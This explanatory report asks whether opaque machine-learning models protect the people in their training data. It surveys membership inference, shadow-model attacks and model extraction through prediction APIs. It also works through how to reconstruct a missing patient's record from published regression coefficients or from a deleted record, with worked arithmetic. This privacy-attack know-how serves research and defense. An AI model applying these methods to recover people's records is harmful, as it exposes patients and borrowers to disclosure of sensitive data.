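# Does Model Opacity Protect the People Whose Data Trained It?

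## What could it mean for an opaque model to protect the people in its training data?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to example records. These records often describe people, such as patients or borrowers, and someone who studies the model can sometimes learn things about them that nobody meant to release, which researchers call leakage. The worry predates modern machine learning. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace it to a study in which Homer and colleagues used published statistics about a collection of genomes to infer whether a particular genome was in it. A neural network is harder to read than summary statistics because it passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and many people assume that a model nobody can read must reveal less about the people in its training data.

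Suppose a hospital wants to publish a tool that estimates a patient's risk of seizure from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It could use a points score such as 2HELPS2B, which its developers fitted to 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The score has six items. Five of them, such as a prior seizure, add one point each, brief rhythmic discharges add two, and the total, from 0 to 7, corresponds to a level of risk. The hospital could instead train a neural network on the same recordings. The network might have a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no doctor could say what any one of them stands for.

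The network seems to reveal less about the 4,772 patients, because a reader can see what each number in the points score summarises about them but cannot do the same with the network's million tangled parameters. However, the points score may protect them better, because its six small whole numbers can hold far less detail about any one patient. Rudin (2018) remarks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that readable models could make privacy problems easier to detect and avoid, but she does not test the idea.

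### Three meanings of "opaque"

People call a model opaque for different reasons. Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated. Her example of a model that is only proprietary is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner released it. In this report, a model is opaque if a person couldn't follow it even with every parameter in hand, and closed if its owner withholds the parameters, whether or not anyone could understand them.

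Some credit bureaus use models that are simple but closed. CRIF, which scores consumers in Germany, tells them that it uses logistic regression, which adds up one weighted contribution per feature and turns the sum into a probability. Such a score is in principle as readable as 2HELPS2B, but CRIF's explanation leaves out the weights.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, used to keep its scoring formula secret but now publishes its criteria. In January 2014 the country's Federal Court of Justice considered whether bureaus had to disclose how they weigh the factors in a score, the law firm Hunton reported at the time. The court sided with SCHUFA, and the legal scholar Jürgen Taeger told the University of Oldenburg that the formula had to remain a trade secret. On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a method that used about 250 data points with twelve published criteria. According to Huertas's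 *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a consumer with no defaults gets 264 points on the payment-default criterion, and one who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. SCHUFA says consumers can easily add up their own points.

Models that are public but hard to interpret are just as common. Anyone can download GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and inspect all 1.5 billion of its parameters, but nobody can predict its next word by reading them.

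| | Parameters published | Parameters withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A person can follow the rule | 2HELPS2B; SCHUFA's 2026 score | COMPAS; CRIF's credit score |
| Too complicated to follow | GPT-2 | A neural network behind a paid web service |

An owner can also withhold explanations of single decisions. A bank with a closed model might tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, which is Rudin's example of a counterfactual explanation. It might instead give a number for each feature's effect on the decision, or refuse her without explanation. Withholding explanations has little effect once the owner publishes the parameters, because anyone who has them can compute most such explanations. For an additive score, the published weights already explain the decision.

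Withholding a model's parameters limits an attacker to black-box access, where she can only send inputs and look at outputs, instead of white-box access, where she has the whole model. Withholding explanations reduces the information in the outputs, and an owner can reduce it further. Hu and colleagues distinguish services that return a full set of confidence scores from those that return only a label. Complexity doesn't restrict what the attacker can access, so it can protect people only if an attack requires someone to understand the model.

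Other people's privacy can be used as a reason not to disclose how a model decides. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a credit bureau claimed trade secrecy over an automated assessment that had led to a woman being refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The Vienna court hearing her case was also concerned about third parties, because checking the bureau's explanation might require a list of other people's scores. The Court of Justice ruled that a company relying on either ground must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case, and that a company must explain a calculation even if it is complex.

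### What can leak

Suppose an attacker targets a patient called Anna. If he has her full record and wants to know whether it was among the 4,772 in the training data, he is attempting membership inference. If he knows most of her record and uses the model to guess the rest, such as whether she has had a seizure before, he is attempting attribute inference. Model inversion works back from the model's outputs to its inputs, and tends to produce a picture of a typical high-risk EEG. Reconstruction recovers whole training records, perhaps including Anna's.

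Researchers name these attacks inconsistently. Hu and colleagues treat attribute inference and model inversion as two names for one attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use "model inversion" only for recovering aggregate details of a class, and call reconstruction "training data extraction".

Membership inference gets the most attention, partly because other attacks build on it. An attacker who can generate plausible records and test each one for membership can do much of what reconstruction requires. Membership can also be sensitive in itself. Knowing that Anna's record helped to train 2HELPS2B would show that her doctors had put her on continuous EEG monitoring. With a model for HIV or cancer treatment, membership could reveal the diagnosis.

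### The membership game

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains a model on it.
2. She flips a coin. On heads she picks a record from the training set; on tails she draws a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
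3. She hands the record, with its true label, to the attacker.
4. The attacker may query the model and may draw further records from the population. He then guesses heads or tails.
5. He wins if his guess matches the coin.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. Because the fresh record comes from the same population, he cannot do better by noticing that a record looks like one a hospital would have. He has to find some trace of that particular record in the model.

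Most attacks score each record, for instance by how confident the model is in the record's true label, since training makes a model fit its own records well. The attacker then picks a threshold and classifies every record above it as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members classified correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members misclassified as members. Raising the threshold lowers both. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

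Averages like these can hide the people who are worst off, as Carlini and colleagues show with two hypothetical attacks. Each is run on 20,000 people, half of them members. Attack A is always right about ten particular members and ten particular non-members, and guesses at random for everyone else. On average, it gets 20 + 9,990 = 10,010 people right, or 50.05%. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, so its average accuracy is the same. Their AUCs are also nearly equal, at about 0.501 for A and 0.5005 for B. But at the strictest threshold, A identifies ten members with no false positives, a true-positive rate of 0.1%, while B is never more than 50.05% likely to be right about anyone.

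Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested a simple attack that uses the model's confidence to guess whether an image was in the training data. The attack guessed right 60% of the time, but when they allowed it to wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, it identified no members. Researchers have since largely settled on measuring attacks by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

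Even that measure can flatter an attack when members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, ask instead how often an accusation is correct. If a fraction p of the people under suspicion are members, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Take an attack that catches 1% of members and wrongly accuses 0.1% of non-members. In a group where half are members, 91% of its accusations are correct. Now let it loose on 100,000 people of whom 1,000 are members: it flags ten members and 99 outsiders, and only 9% of its accusations are correct. Anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been in the data. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% precision where one person in ten is a member, along with other conditions on the data, the model and the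 cost of the attack, and they conclude that existing attacks on classifiers pose a weak threat in realistic settings.

That is a fair warning about models trained on a small sample of a large population. It matters less when the attacker has already narrowed down the candidates, perhaps because he knows that Anna spent a week in that hospital that year. It also doesn't apply to an attack like A, which makes no false accusations and so has perfect precision however rare members are. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that when a whole dataset comes from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction clinic, membership alone can violate someone's privacy.

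### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) shows how an attacker who has never seen a model's training set can learn to infer from the model's outputs whether a record was in it. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and uses them to train several "shadow models", in the same way as the target if possible. He knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so he can run records through them and label every output "in" or "out". He then trains another model to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the target's outputs. If he has no suitable records, he can generate them from population statistics or by querying the target with invented records until it responds to one with high confidence.

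Carlini and colleagues improved the method by testing each record separately. A high-confidence prediction for Anna is weak evidence that her record was in the training data if her EEG is so ordinary that any model would get it right. So the attacker trains some shadow models with her record and some without it, then checks which group's predictions for her the target model's more closely resemble. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, found that the most exposed members are mostly records that the target model predicts well but models trained without them predict badly. A patient with an unusual EEG is therefore more likely to be identified than a patient with a typical EEG.

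Dodd and colleagues estimate that the best attacks require training tens to hundreds of extra models, each needing as much computation as the target. This is quick for a small model. Rudin's readable alternative to COMPAS, a list of three if-then rules, took under a minute to train, so training a hundred shadow copies would take less than two hours. For a large network, the expense could deter most attackers. A big model may therefore get some protection from how much it costs to train, but that protection would be the same if the model were readable, because the attacker only compares how the models behave and doesn't have to understand any of them.

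### Members and everybody else

A study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who never took part. An insurer who raises a smoker's premium because of the study may have harmed her, but not because anyone used her record. Shokri and colleagues give a similar example from genetics. If a model uncovers a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic risk of disease, anyone can apply that correlation to people who were never in the data and whom the model's creator has never heard of. The Dalenius desideratum, an old privacy standard, would forbid this because it requires that a model reveal nothing about a person that people could not have known without it, but no useful model can meet that standard.

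A model's creator can limit the extra risk a person faces from being in the training data. To test for that risk, one can remove the person's record, retrain the model, and check whether an attacker learns less. Membership inference measures this kind of leakage almost by definition. Differential privacy relies on the same comparison, since it mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of trained models.

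Attribute inference is harder to classify. Anyone who reads the 2HELPS2B score can learn that brief rhythmic discharges, which add two points, go with a higher risk of seizures. An attacker who sees such discharges on Anna's EEG and guesses that she went on to have seizures is using general medical knowledge, and he could have made the same guess if she had never been in the hospital's files. Withholding the score might stop him, but it would also keep the finding from her doctors. If his guesses are more accurate for the 4,772 patients than for similar patients elsewhere, the extra accuracy is leakage.

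## Why can an additive score give away the records behind it?

The best argument that a neural network protects patients better than an additive score is about how each model's parameters are computed from the data, and has little to do with whether anyone can read the model. When a hospital fits a logistic regression, its software looks for the coefficients, the weights on each feature, that minimize the total error. Usually exactly one set of coefficients does. Every patient's record appears in the equations that determine this set, and the equations are simple enough for an attacker to work backward from the coefficients to the records. A neural network has no comparable equations. Its training starts from random parameters and stops when the results look good enough, and a different random start would have led to quite different parameters from the same records.

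If that is right, an attacker can invert a rule that is simple enough for a doctor to follow. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that exact inversion is possible for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, if the attacker already knows almost all of the training data.

### Solving for the missing record

Linear regression is the easiest case to follow. Suppose a clinic fits a line that predicts how many days a patient will stay, y, from the number of seizures she had in the week before, x. The line has an intercept, which is the prediction for a patient with no seizures, and a slope. A patient's residual is her actual stay minus the predicted one, and the software chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. For that line, two equations hold exactly:

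sum of residuals = 0

sum of (x × residual) = 0

If the residuals added up to more than zero, raising the whole line a little would reduce the squared error, so the line could not be the best one. The equation with x in it means that tilting the line cannot reduce the squared error either.

The clinic has four patients. The attacker knows the records of three of them, (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), but not Anna's, which is (5, 11). The clinic publishes its line, y = 0.25 + 2x, and he uses it to work out Anna's record as follows.

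1. He works out the line's predictions for the three patients he knows: 0.25, 2.25 and 4.25. Their residuals are 0.75, 0.75 and −2.25, which add up to −0.75.
2. All four residuals must add up to zero, so Anna's is 0.75.
3. He multiplies each known residual by that patient's x and adds up the results: 0 + 0.75 − 4.5 = −3.75. With Anna included the total must be zero, so her x times 0.75 is 3.75, and her x is 5.
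4. The line predicts 10.25 days for a patient with five seizures. Adding her residual gives 11.

Each further feature adds one unknown to the missing record and one equation to the system, so the method works for any number of features. In the general solution of Balle and colleagues, the attacker takes the prediction minus the actual value for every known record and adds these up to get a total, S. If the software penalized large coefficients, as it often does, he adds the strength of the penalty, λ, times the intercept. Then, for every feature j,

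missing x_j = (sum of known x_j × (prediction − actual) + λ × coefficient j) / S

missing y = prediction for the missing record + S

In the example λ is 0 and S is 0.75, so x is 3.75 / 0.75 = 5. (The published theorem multiplies two terms in the formula for y where it should add them, which would put Anna's stay at 10.25 days.) In logistic regression, the prediction is a probability, and the actual value is 1 for a patient who had the outcome and 0 for one who did not. Without a penalty, only a patient who had the outcome can have a positive residual, so the attacker learns Anna's diagnosis before working out any of her features.

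The attack requires only that the coefficients are the exact optimum, so it makes no difference whether the model overfits. Even a model that predicts badly can meet this condition. The clinic's line, for example, is off by more than two days for one of its own patients.

The attack fails for a patient whose stay matches what the other records predict. The line through the three known patients alone is y = 1.5 + 0.5x, which predicts a four-day stay for someone with five seizures. If Anna had stayed four days, adding her record would have left the line unchanged, and the attacker could have concluded only that her record was somewhere on it. The further a patient departs from the pattern of the others, the more precisely the equations determine her record.

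Rounding disrupts the attack more. Suppose the clinic rounds its intercept to 0 and publishes y = 2x. The known residuals become 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero, so the attacker infers that Anna's residual is zero. The equation for x then requires her x times zero to equal 3, which is impossible. If the clinic rounds the intercept to 0.3 instead, the attacker gets x = 4.3 and y = 9.9, which are close to Anna's true values but wrong.

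Rounding is more effective with more data, because the error in the intercept is added to the sum once for every known record. With 4,771 known records, an intercept that is off by 0.0001 would shift the sum by about 0.48, more than half of Anna's residual. This attack therefore doesn't work on a points score with small whole-number weights, such as 2HELPS2B.

### How much the attacker has to know

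Few attackers could meet the conditions, and Balle and colleagues call their attacker "powerful, albeit unrealistic". Someone using this method against the EEG data from the last section would need 4,771 complete records, the unrounded coefficients and the exact training settings, and would recover only one patient's record. An attacker missing two records would have twice as many unknowns but the same number of equations.

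Researchers study an attacker who knows every record but one because a model that resists this attacker will also resist anyone who knows less. The definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

The same attacker can test whether networks are harder to invert. Balle and colleagues had no equations to solve, so they trained thousands of copies of a small image classifier, each on the records the attacker knows plus one extra image. They then trained another network to reconstruct the extra image from a copy's parameters. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for guessing the most similar image the attacker already had.

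However, that attacker also knew the random parameters that training started from. When the attacker did not know them, the error rose to 0.0695, worse than the guess, and training 500 copies for each extra image did not help. The network's partial protection came from the secret random start, so a network that anyone could read would have it too. Logistic regression lacks this protection because its training arrives at the same optimum from any start.

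Deleting a record can give an attacker the missing information with much less effort. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) considered someone who sees a model's parameters before and after its owner removes one person's record and refits the model. Suppose Anna asks the clinic to delete her data, and the clinic refits its line to the other three patients, which gives y = 1.5 + 0.5x. The old line minus the new one is −1.25 + 1.5x.

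The attacker doesn't need any of the other patients' records now. He needs only the average of x among the clinic's patients, which is 2, and the average of x squared, which is 7.5, and he can estimate both from similar patients elsewhere. He calculates

−1.25 + 1.5 × 2 = 1.75

−1.25 × 2 + 1.5 × 7.5 = 8.75

and divides 8.75 by 1.75 to get Anna's five seizures.

Bertran and colleagues tried this on linear regressions that predict income from census survey answers in New York, California and Texas. They recovered the deleted person's answers almost perfectly, although the regressions explained only about 30% of the variation in income. With logistic regression the equation is only approximately true, and the reconstructions were less exact, though many were still close. Anna would have been safer if she had never asked for her data to be deleted. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*,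 a 2026 paper, traces the problem to the goal of making deletion mimic perfect retraining, because any standard with that goal allows someone to compare the versions before and after.

Publishing several regressions on the same people can have a similar effect. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) considers a database with one secret column and several regressions that predict it. Each published regression gives an attacker more equations about the secret column, which they can solve together if they know the other columns. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves a broader result for convex problems, which include these regressions. If a training method is accurate on every possible distribution of data, an attacker can recover a constant fraction of its training records in a reasonable time. But the attacker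 chooses a distribution that is especially hard to learn, so ordinary patient records may not be exposed to the same degree.

### Recovering coefficients that the owner withholds

All of these attacks need the coefficients, but if the model is a logistic regression, it hardly helps for a hospital to keep them secret and show outsiders only the predictions. Anyone who sees a predicted probability p can compute its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which equals the intercept plus the sum of each feature times its coefficient.

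Suppose a website gives a risk of 20% for a patient with every feature set to zero. The intercept is the log-odds of that risk, log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. If ticking one box raises the risk to 50%, the log-odds rise to 0, so the coefficient for that box is 1.39. One query for each remaining feature gives the other coefficients.

A score with d features therefore takes d + 1 exact queries to copy, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They tested this on logistic regressions they had fitted to public datasets. The attacks took 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many people are in the training data.

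The owner can make a model harder to copy by returning less information. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted labels, they needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as with probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, but rounding to two or three weakened it. Neural networks also took more queries to copy. One with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, five per parameter, before the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs.

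Two things limit what an attacker gains from this. He has to be able to choose the inputs, which he can do on a public website but much less freely with a credit bureau that scores only real applicants. Also, coefficients accurate enough to copy a model's predictions may not be accurate enough to solve for a missing patient's record, because small errors add up over thousands of records. They can still be accurate enough for cruder attacks.

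### The attack on LORIS

LORIS is a logistic regression that estimates how likely a cancer patient is to respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. Tian-Gen Chang and colleagues introduced it in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy* (2024). It uses six features: the number of mutations in the tumor, earlier drug treatment, age, cancer type and two blood measurements. Each cancer type has its own coefficient, so the model has 22 parameters in all. Anyone can use it on a US government website, and the National Cancer Institute's *Interpretable AI Helps Predict the Effectiveness of Immunotherapy* presents it as a "white box", a model whose reasoning people can follow.

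In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which of six public cohorts, or groups of patients from particular studies, the developers had used to train the model. They did not try to identify individual patients. Two of the cohorts, with 964 and 515 patients, are parts of one original dataset. The others have 453, 198, 104 and 35 patients.

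The attack relies on shadow models and doesn't use the equations that Balle and colleagues solved. The attacker knows the training method apart from some settings, and he has the records of all six cohorts. For every combination of cohorts and settings he trains 100 models. He then describes each model by whatever he would be able to see of the real one, at one of three levels of access:

- **Labels:** the model's yes-or-no predictions for a fixed set of 100 patients.
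- **Probabilities:** its exact probabilities for the same 100 patients.
- **Parameters:** all the numbers inside it.

Finally, he trains a small neural network to tell from these descriptions which cohorts a model learned from.

The attack used the coefficients Chang and colleagues had released and gave the 964-patient cohort a score of 1.0000, where 1 means certainty that the cohort was in the training data. No other cohort scored above 0.0007. The identification was correct, as Chang and colleagues had reported training LORIS on that cohort.

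Pareja Monturiol and colleagues then pretended not to have the coefficients and rebuilt them through the website. The site accepts only positive values, so they could not enter zeros. Instead, they could compare two invented patients who differed in one feature and divide the difference in log-odds by the difference in that feature. The site rounds its probabilities, which made the rebuilt coefficients noisier.

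With these, the correct cohort still scored 0.9944, but the 515-patient cohort, which Chang and colleagues had used only for testing, scored 0.8138. The two groups resemble each other because they come from the same dataset. An attacker without the published answer might well have wrongly concluded that both were in the training data.

To find out whether LORIS was unusual, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues compared three kinds of model trained for the same task: a single logistic regression, an average of many logistic regressions fitted to different parts of the data, which is how Chang and colleagues built LORIS, and a small neural network with 818 parameters. The neural networks predicted about as well as the logistic regressions on patients outside their training data.

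The table shows how often the attack was right about whether a cohort was in the training data, where guessing would score 0.5. In the harder test, the attacker had to tell whether a model was trained on the 964 patients alone or also on the smallest cohort, 35 people with rare tumors.

| Test | Model | Labels | Probabilities | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six cohorts | Single logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
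| | Averaged logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Neural network | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 35 patients added to 964 | Single logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| | Averaged logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| | Neural network | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The network has the lowest score in almost every column of the table, but this is weaker evidence that opaque models are safer than it first appears. Its lowest score on the six cohorts, 0.63 from parameters, understates what an attacker could learn. Someone who has the parameters can run the network on the same 100 patients, collect the probabilities and get 0.86. Having more information can't leave the attacker worse off, so the 0.63 reflects a weak attack. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest that it is hard to extract structured information from a network's parameters. One reason is that swapping two units in the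 same layer, along with their connections, reorders the parameters without changing any prediction, so networks that behave identically can look very different to an attacker who compares them number by number.

That leaves 0.86 for the network against 0.91 for the single logistic regression. The network did no better at hiding the three largest cohorts. The attack was right about them at least 99% of the time using the network's probabilities, compared with 96% to 99% for the logistic regression. The network did better only on the three smaller cohorts. The widest gap was on the cohort with 104 patients, where the attack was right 78% of the time for the network and 96% for the logistic regression.

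Averaging made a bigger difference than the type of model. Each single logistic regression in this experiment was trained on a random 80% of the data, so two models built from the same cohorts had somewhat different coefficients, and this variation partly hid which cohorts they came from. Averaging 60 fits removed most of the variation and made the effect of the cohorts easier to see. The averaged model predicted no better than a single fit. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues advise against averaging logistic regressions for release, although developers often do it to get a more stable model. Both versions are equally easy to read, so the advice does not depend on readability.

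The 35-patient test is the best evidence in the network's favor, because the attack did barely better than guessing at every level of access. But the test also suited the network. The attacker ran each model on 100 patients drawn at random from all six cohorts, so on average only one or two of them would have belonged to the group of 35. That hardly matters for a logistic regression, since its probabilities for almost any varied set of patients determine all its coefficients. A network, however, can fit its training records closely without changing much elsewhere, so an attacker who ran it on all 35 patients might have done better. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did not try this. They also did not average the predictions of several networks, which would have been the fair comparison with the averaged regression.

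Even a perfect score in these tests is weak evidence that an attacker could tell whether a single patient was in the training data. The attacker must already have the records of everyone in the cohort, and learns only that the group as a whole was used. Together, 35 people also change the coefficients much more than one person does.

Bertran and colleagues tried to tell which people were in the training data of linear models that predict income, using 64 shadow models and the record-by-record method of Carlini and colleagues. When they had only one version of a model to attack, they did barely better than guessing. They attribute this to linear models having few parameters compared with neural networks.

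## Does a more complex model remember more about individuals?

If linear models reveal little about individuals because they have few parameters, neural networks should reveal more because they have many. This is the main argument against the idea that opacity protects people. A model cannot reveal more about its training data than it stores, and opaque models can usually store far more than readable ones.

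### How much a model can hold

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have had a seizure, and an attacker has no idea whether Anna is one of them. His uncertainty is one bit. If the model makes him 90% sure that she has had one, his uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so he has gained 0.53 bits from the model. The mutual information between a record and a model is this drop in uncertainty, averaged over all possible records and models.

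Suppose a hospital publishes a points score with six whole-number weights, each between −5 and 5. Each weight can take 11 values, so there are 11⁶, or 1,771,561, possible scores. Because 21 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them (6 × log₂ 11 = 20.8), the six weights can reveal at most about 21 bits about all the hospital's patients combined, however many there are.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, state the general rule for records drawn independently from one population:

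sum of the information about each record ≤ information about the whole dataset ≤ size of the model in bits

The first step holds because independent records share no information, so a bit about one patient cannot also count as a bit about another. The table applies the rule to four models, each trained on 1,000 people's records. An ordinary parameter counts as 32 bits, the memory a computer typically uses to store one.

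| Model | Most it can hold | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Six whole-number weights from −5 to 5 | 21 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Regression with 22 parameters, like LORIS | 704 bits | 0.7 bits |
| Network with 818 parameters | 26,176 bits | 26 bits |
| Network with a million parameters | 32 million bits | 32,000 bits |

The hospital has to count the information in everything it releases. If it used the data to choose its six items from 50 candidates, that choice can carry another 24 bits. Readable models can also hold more as they grow, for example when a decision tree gains leaves.

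These numbers limit how well anyone can play the membership game. Suppose the hospital flips a coin for each of 2,000 patients to decide whether to use her record, and then publishes the six weights. The 21 bits come to about 0.01 bits per flip, so even an attacker with all 2,000 records and unlimited computing power could guess at most 56% of the flips correctly on average, compared with 50% by chance.

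But the 21 bits need not be spread evenly. They could show for certain whether each of 20 patients was in the data and reveal nothing about the other 1,980. Something like this can happen by accident. If one of the six items is a rare genetic syndrome that only Anna had, her outcome alone determines its weight. Someone who knows she was the hospital's only patient with the syndrome can tell from a weight of +5 that she later had seizures.

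The average also applies only if the attacker doesn't know the other records. Someone who knows all of them except Anna's can use everything the model holds to work out hers. This is why Balle and colleagues' equations can recover a complete record from a regression that holds less than one bit per patient on average.

A model does not necessarily use all its capacity. The 818-parameter network can store 37 times as much as the 22-parameter regression, yet Pareja Monturiol and colleagues found it harder to tell which groups of cancer patients were used to train the network than which were used to train the regression.

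### The gap between training records and new ones

A model that memorizes its training records does better on them than on new ones. This difference, called the generalization gap, gives an attacker a simple way to guess whether a record was in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, calculated how well this method works. They measured success by the membership advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

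Suppose a network predicts the right outcome for 95% of its training patients and 80% of new ones. The attacker calls everyone it gets right a member. He catches 95% of members and wrongly accuses 80% of non-members, so his advantage is 0.15, exactly the generalization gap. The same idea works for models that predict a number, as long as the error on a record can't exceed some maximum, B. The attacker accuses each person with probability 1 − error/B, and then

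advantage = (average error on new records − average error on training records) / B

An attacker can test whether a patient was in the training data using only the model's prediction and the true outcome, without shadow models or the parameters. He can learn little from a six-item score trained on thousands of patients, because the score is too simple to fit the quirks of individual patients and predicts about as well for new ones.

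However, a small gap doesn't mean that everyone is safe. Yeom and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with the training software can produce a model that predicts new records almost as well as before but reveals exactly who was in the training data. They did this with image-recognition networks and lost very little accuracy. The model must be large enough to store the membership information, though. Recording which 1,000 of 2,000 candidates were members takes almost 2,000 bits, so the attack could not work on a 21-bit score.

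Networks can expose people without any tampering. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, attacked networks that did about as well on new records as on their training records. They picked out unusual records and tested each one with shadow models trained without it. Among 20,000 images of handwritten digits, they found 16 whose presence in the training data they could infer with over 90% precision in 74% of the networks. On medical data, the attack identified five cancer patients with 89% precision, but in only 3% of the networks.

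Long and colleagues conclude that a record is exposed when it affects the model in a way that no other record would. A strong effect is not enough if many similar records would have had the same one. The effect can also appear in the model's predictions about other people. For one person in a set of census records, the researchers learned nothing from the networks' predictions about that person, but predictions about other people showed that the person was in the training data for roughly 15% of the networks, with no false positives.

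The generalization gap is the average difference in accuracy between training images and new ones, so it can miss what a model remembers about unusual individuals. Dodd and colleagues tested how well the gap predicts the success of the strongest attack across ten image classifier designs and four datasets. The gap explained 68% of the variation in the attack's success. The share of new images on which the model did worse than on 99.9% of its training images explained 94%. A developer who reports only that a model is equally accurate on patients in its training data and new ones has therefore not shown that it protects unusual patients.

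### More parameters than patients

Models with more parameters than training records can fit every record perfectly, including its random noise. Many large neural networks do this and still predict well on new data, so a developer may see no reason to use fewer parameters.

Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) proved in *Parameters or Privacy* that extra parameters can reduce privacy. They studied linear regression with more coefficients than records, which can arise when researchers have thousands of genetic measurements for a few hundred patients. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the standard method picks the set with the smallest coefficients.

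For a patient in the training data, the model's prediction equals her actual outcome, so predictions for members vary as much as real outcomes do. But predictions for new patients move closer to the average as the number of coefficients grows. An extreme prediction is therefore a sign that the patient was in the training data, and the attacker can use it without knowing her true outcome.

With twice as many coefficients as patients, predictions vary equally for training patients and new patients, so the attacker learns nothing. With fewer coefficients, new patients get the more extreme predictions, which also helps the attacker. If the model uses only a small fraction of the features that affect the outcome, their formula gives a membership advantage of about 0.32 with five times as many coefficients as patients and about 0.80 with a hundred times as many. The advantage approaches 1 as the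 number of coefficients grows.

The proof assumes that the features follow a normal distribution and that the attacker knows how predictions vary for members and non-members. Simulations with three other kinds of model showed the same trend. In one simulation, the model fitted a curve to a patient's blood glucose readings, and the attacker tried to work out whether she had visited the hospital at a particular time.

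A regression with thousands of coefficients is still an additive score, and anyone can look up what each feature contributes. It is vulnerable because it has so many coefficients. Penalizing large coefficients, a common way to stop a model from memorizing, made the problem worse, because it pulled predictions toward the average more for new patients than for patients in the training data.

The same four researchers and Daniel LeJeune later found, in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023), that larger models can be safer if their owners train them differently. They trained networks of different widths to classify shoppers by their purchases, recognize images and translate sentences. When they stopped training each network at the point where it did best on new data, the wider networks were more accurate but easier to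 attack, as the earlier proof would suggest.

They then compared networks with equal accuracy. A wide network needs fewer passes through the data to reach a given accuracy, because it learns the general pattern faster than it memorizes individual records. If training stops at that point, the wide network is harder to attack than an equally accurate narrow one. Among networks that were equally easy to attack, the wider ones were more accurate.

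They found the same effect in theory for logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, but the penalty has to grow with the model. If it stays fixed while the number of parameters grows without limit, even an attack that uses one threshold for everyone becomes perfect. They do not claim that larger models always have this benefit, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone. The results suggest that a hospital that has already decided to use a network should consider a large one and stop its training early, but they don't show that the network would be safer than a six-item score, which was not tested.

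### How much large networks memorize

The 32 bits per parameter in the table are much more than networks use in practice. To measure how much they use, Morris and colleagues trained language models to memorize sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments). Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about them. The researchers gave each model more and more sequences until the total it stored stopped rising.

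The models' capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found a similar figure, 3.95 bits per parameter, when they retrained all the parameters of a small language model. They mainly studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train on top of an existing model and often share as separate files. The adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter.

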